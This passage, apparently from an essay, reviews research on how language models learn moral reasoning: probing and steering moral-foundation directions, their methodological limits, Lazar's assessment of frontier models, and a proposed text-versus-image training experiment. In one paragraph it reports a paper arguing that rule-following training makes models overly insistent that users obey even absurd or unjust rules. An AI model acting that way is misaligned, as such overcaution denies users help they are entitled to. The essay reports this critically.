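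*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained on labelled moral examples, as Delphi was, handles a new case well only if it has trained on a similar one. In one experiment, the researchers trained BERT, a small model from 2018, to sort cases by Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into a few basic kinds, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 210,000 brought little or no improvement on new cases. By contrast, training on more film reviews steadily improved the model's ability to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

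The labels may partly explain the poor result. One case, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party", is labeled authority, though many people would label it care. A model can't learn a pattern that the labels don't follow. BERT is also much smaller than current models, so this experiment is weak evidence of what larger models can learn.

### What a linear probe can and cannot prove

As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple test for whether those numbers contain some piece of information. It multiplies each activation, *h*, by a weight, *w*, and adds up the results together with a constant, *b*:

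*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

If the weighted sum of the model's activations is positive, the probe classifies the sentence as, for example, moral, and otherwise as neutral. Researchers find the weights from labelled examples without changing the model. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain this distinction in a form that is easy to extract. Researchers can also treat the weights as a direction in the space of possible activations.

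*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* tested three base models with one probe for each of six moral foundations (the usual five and liberty). Each probe learned to tell moral sentences from similar neutral ones using 32 pairs, and the probes were almost always right on new sentences. At the start of the smallest model's pre-training, the probes did no better than chance, but after 5,000 steps they were right 97% of the time. So the model acquired this information by learning to predict text, without post-training.

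The six directions were also related. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. The average for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, was 0.013. The model therefore distinguishes care from loyalty but also represents something they share.

What they share may not be morality. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also more emotional than neutral sentences, and the paper acknowledges the lack of a control experiment that could separate morality from emotion. A probe finds whatever feature separates the examples, and the researchers' label may not be the best description of that feature.

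Small samples are another limitation. A probe for the smallest model has 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so it can fit those sentences without learning anything that generalizes. It has to be judged on new sentences, and there were only 16 of these for each foundation. Even a perfect score on 16 sentences is statistically compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 79%.

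Another limitation is that these probes separate sentences about moral matters from sentences about other things, rather than right from wrong. They could give the same result for a sentence that condemns the doctor's lie and one that praises it. Researchers could instead train a probe to separate wrong acts from innocent ones, but people would have to label the acts first. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the model had information about what those people call wrong.

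Finally, a probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds in its activations. Similarly, handwriting may reveal that the writer of a letter was left-handed, even though this has nothing to do with the letter's content. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

### Changing what the model says

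In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models: seven base models and their post-trained versions. To find a direction for a moral foundation such as care, they averaged a model's activations for scenarios about care and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They then added a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. Adding more of a direction strengthened the model's endorsement of the matching value, and subtracting it weakened that endorsement. The effect was regular for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

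The directions also applied to ordinary writing. In all seven base models, they helped to identify which Reddit posts people had labelled as expressing each foundation, though in some cases only weakly. Post-training changed this structure, which the base models already had. It made care easier to detect in Llama-3.1-8B, but made all five foundations harder to detect in Qwen2.5-7B. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers found the directions with one set of texts and tested them on another.

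These results bear mostly on meaning. They go further than the finding that models' representations of colour words match the structure of colour, because they show that the internal states affect what models say about care or loyalty. But a state that tracked what a caring person would say would affect the questionnaire answers in the same way. Adding these directions also shifted the models' answers about political ideology in ways that matched known links between people's moral values and their politics. We should expect this if the directions partly represent how different kinds of people talk.

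Yu and colleagues think their results support the psychological view that morality has several distinct dimensions and doesn't reduce to harm. This is less convincing, because they sorted the scenarios into five foundations before looking for five directions. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, an algorithm grouped moral sentences by their activations alone, and the groups hardly matched the foundations, with agreement of at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Models can evidently tell the foundations apart, but they don't seem to organise moral writing around them.

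The same paper's finding that models represent a dilemma as more than the values in conflict also calls for some caution. The paper suggests that much of the additional content is probably style, since the dilemmas were brief stories and the other examples were single statements.

### How good are the best models?

None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar assesses models closer to that standard. Lazar, who worked on both the survey and the experiments by Kilov's group, writes that until about mid-2022 he considered the idea of a morally competent AI system fanciful. He now thinks the systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human".

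One of his reasons is that a leading model asked about a hard moral problem will almost always give a more sensible answer than most people would. This evidence is informal, like davidad's impressions from long conversations with models, but sceptics can easily check it themselves. He also points out that models decide which requests to refuse for millions of users and mostly do it well. But developers train them specifically to do this, so their success is weak evidence of what they learned from reading.

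Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. Post-training is supposed to strengthen the disposition, but it can have side effects. He describes a paper from his group which argues that training models to follow rules has also made them too insistent that users follow rules, even absurd or unjust ones. Such a model might be able to explain why a rule is unjust and still refuse to help someone get around it, so testing only its refusals could underestimate what it understands.

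He judges competence by skill in handling moral reasons rather than by agreement with the right answers, because he thinks tests should allow for reasonable disagreement about deep moral questions. So when he calls models more adept than most people, he is referring to this skill, which is closer to understanding than to knowledge of which acts are wrong. Someone can weigh reasons with great skill and still start from mistaken values, as many clever defenders of slavery did.

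He also asks why models learn good moral reasoning when their training data contains so much bad reasoning. Part of the answer may be that they learn both. Lazar describes a theory that a base model contains a vast number of possible characters and post-training selects one of them. On this theory, the model learns the wise adviser from text along with the fanatic and the flatterer, and developers have to recognise which one is wise. Results from Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that a base model can identify the common view without developers' help, but the common view isn't always wise.

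### Comparing models that have and haven't seen pictures

The leading models have also trained on images, so their successes don't show that text alone is enough. The most direct test would compare models that differ only in whether they were trained on images, but none of the experiments above does this. Only 5 of the 69 papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues used anything other than text in their tests.

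The experiments by Kilov and colleagues happened to include two models that handle only text, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, and two that also accept images, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. On the new cases, Llama did about as well as the public at identifying what mattered, and Claude and Gemini did worse. But the models also differ in size, training data and post-training, so the result doesn't show that images are useless.

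A proper experiment would start by training copies of one untrained model on the same text. One group would also train on photographs and videos with captions. A second would get only the captions, so that both groups train on the same amount of text. A third would get the captions with the wrong pictures, to check whether any benefit came merely from extra training. Each group would need several copies, since identically trained models can still differ by chance. The models needn't be large, as probes have found moral structure in one with only 1.5 billion parameters.

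The researchers would then test the models on two kinds of new case, all described in writing. In some, the wrong would depend on promises, permission or ownership, as when a lawyer hides a settlement offer from a client. In others, it would depend on how something looks, sounds or feels, as when a worker falls onto his back without crying out and his supervisor tells him to carry on. In a case like the worker's, the models could first estimate how badly he was hurt, and the researchers could compare the estimates with what people said after similar falls. Some of the scoring would then not depend on anyone's moral opinion.

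If pictures supply something that writing lacks, the models trained on them should do better mainly on the second kind of case. But this could mean only that they were better at judging injuries, while all the models knew equally well that it is wrong to make an injured man work. Pictures would then have improved their knowledge of the facts that a moral verdict depends on, but not their grasp of the moral principle.

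If pictures made no difference, that wouldn't show that text is enough either. Pictures don't convey how much a fall hurts, so the models trained with them might lack the same thing as those trained on text alone. To find out how much the models depend on people who have felt pain, researchers could train another group of copies after removing first-hand accounts of pain from the text. If these copies still recognised that the supervisor was wrong but badly underestimated the injury, that would show that the other models had learned how much falls hurt from those accounts, and that the rest of the text was enough to judge the supervisor.
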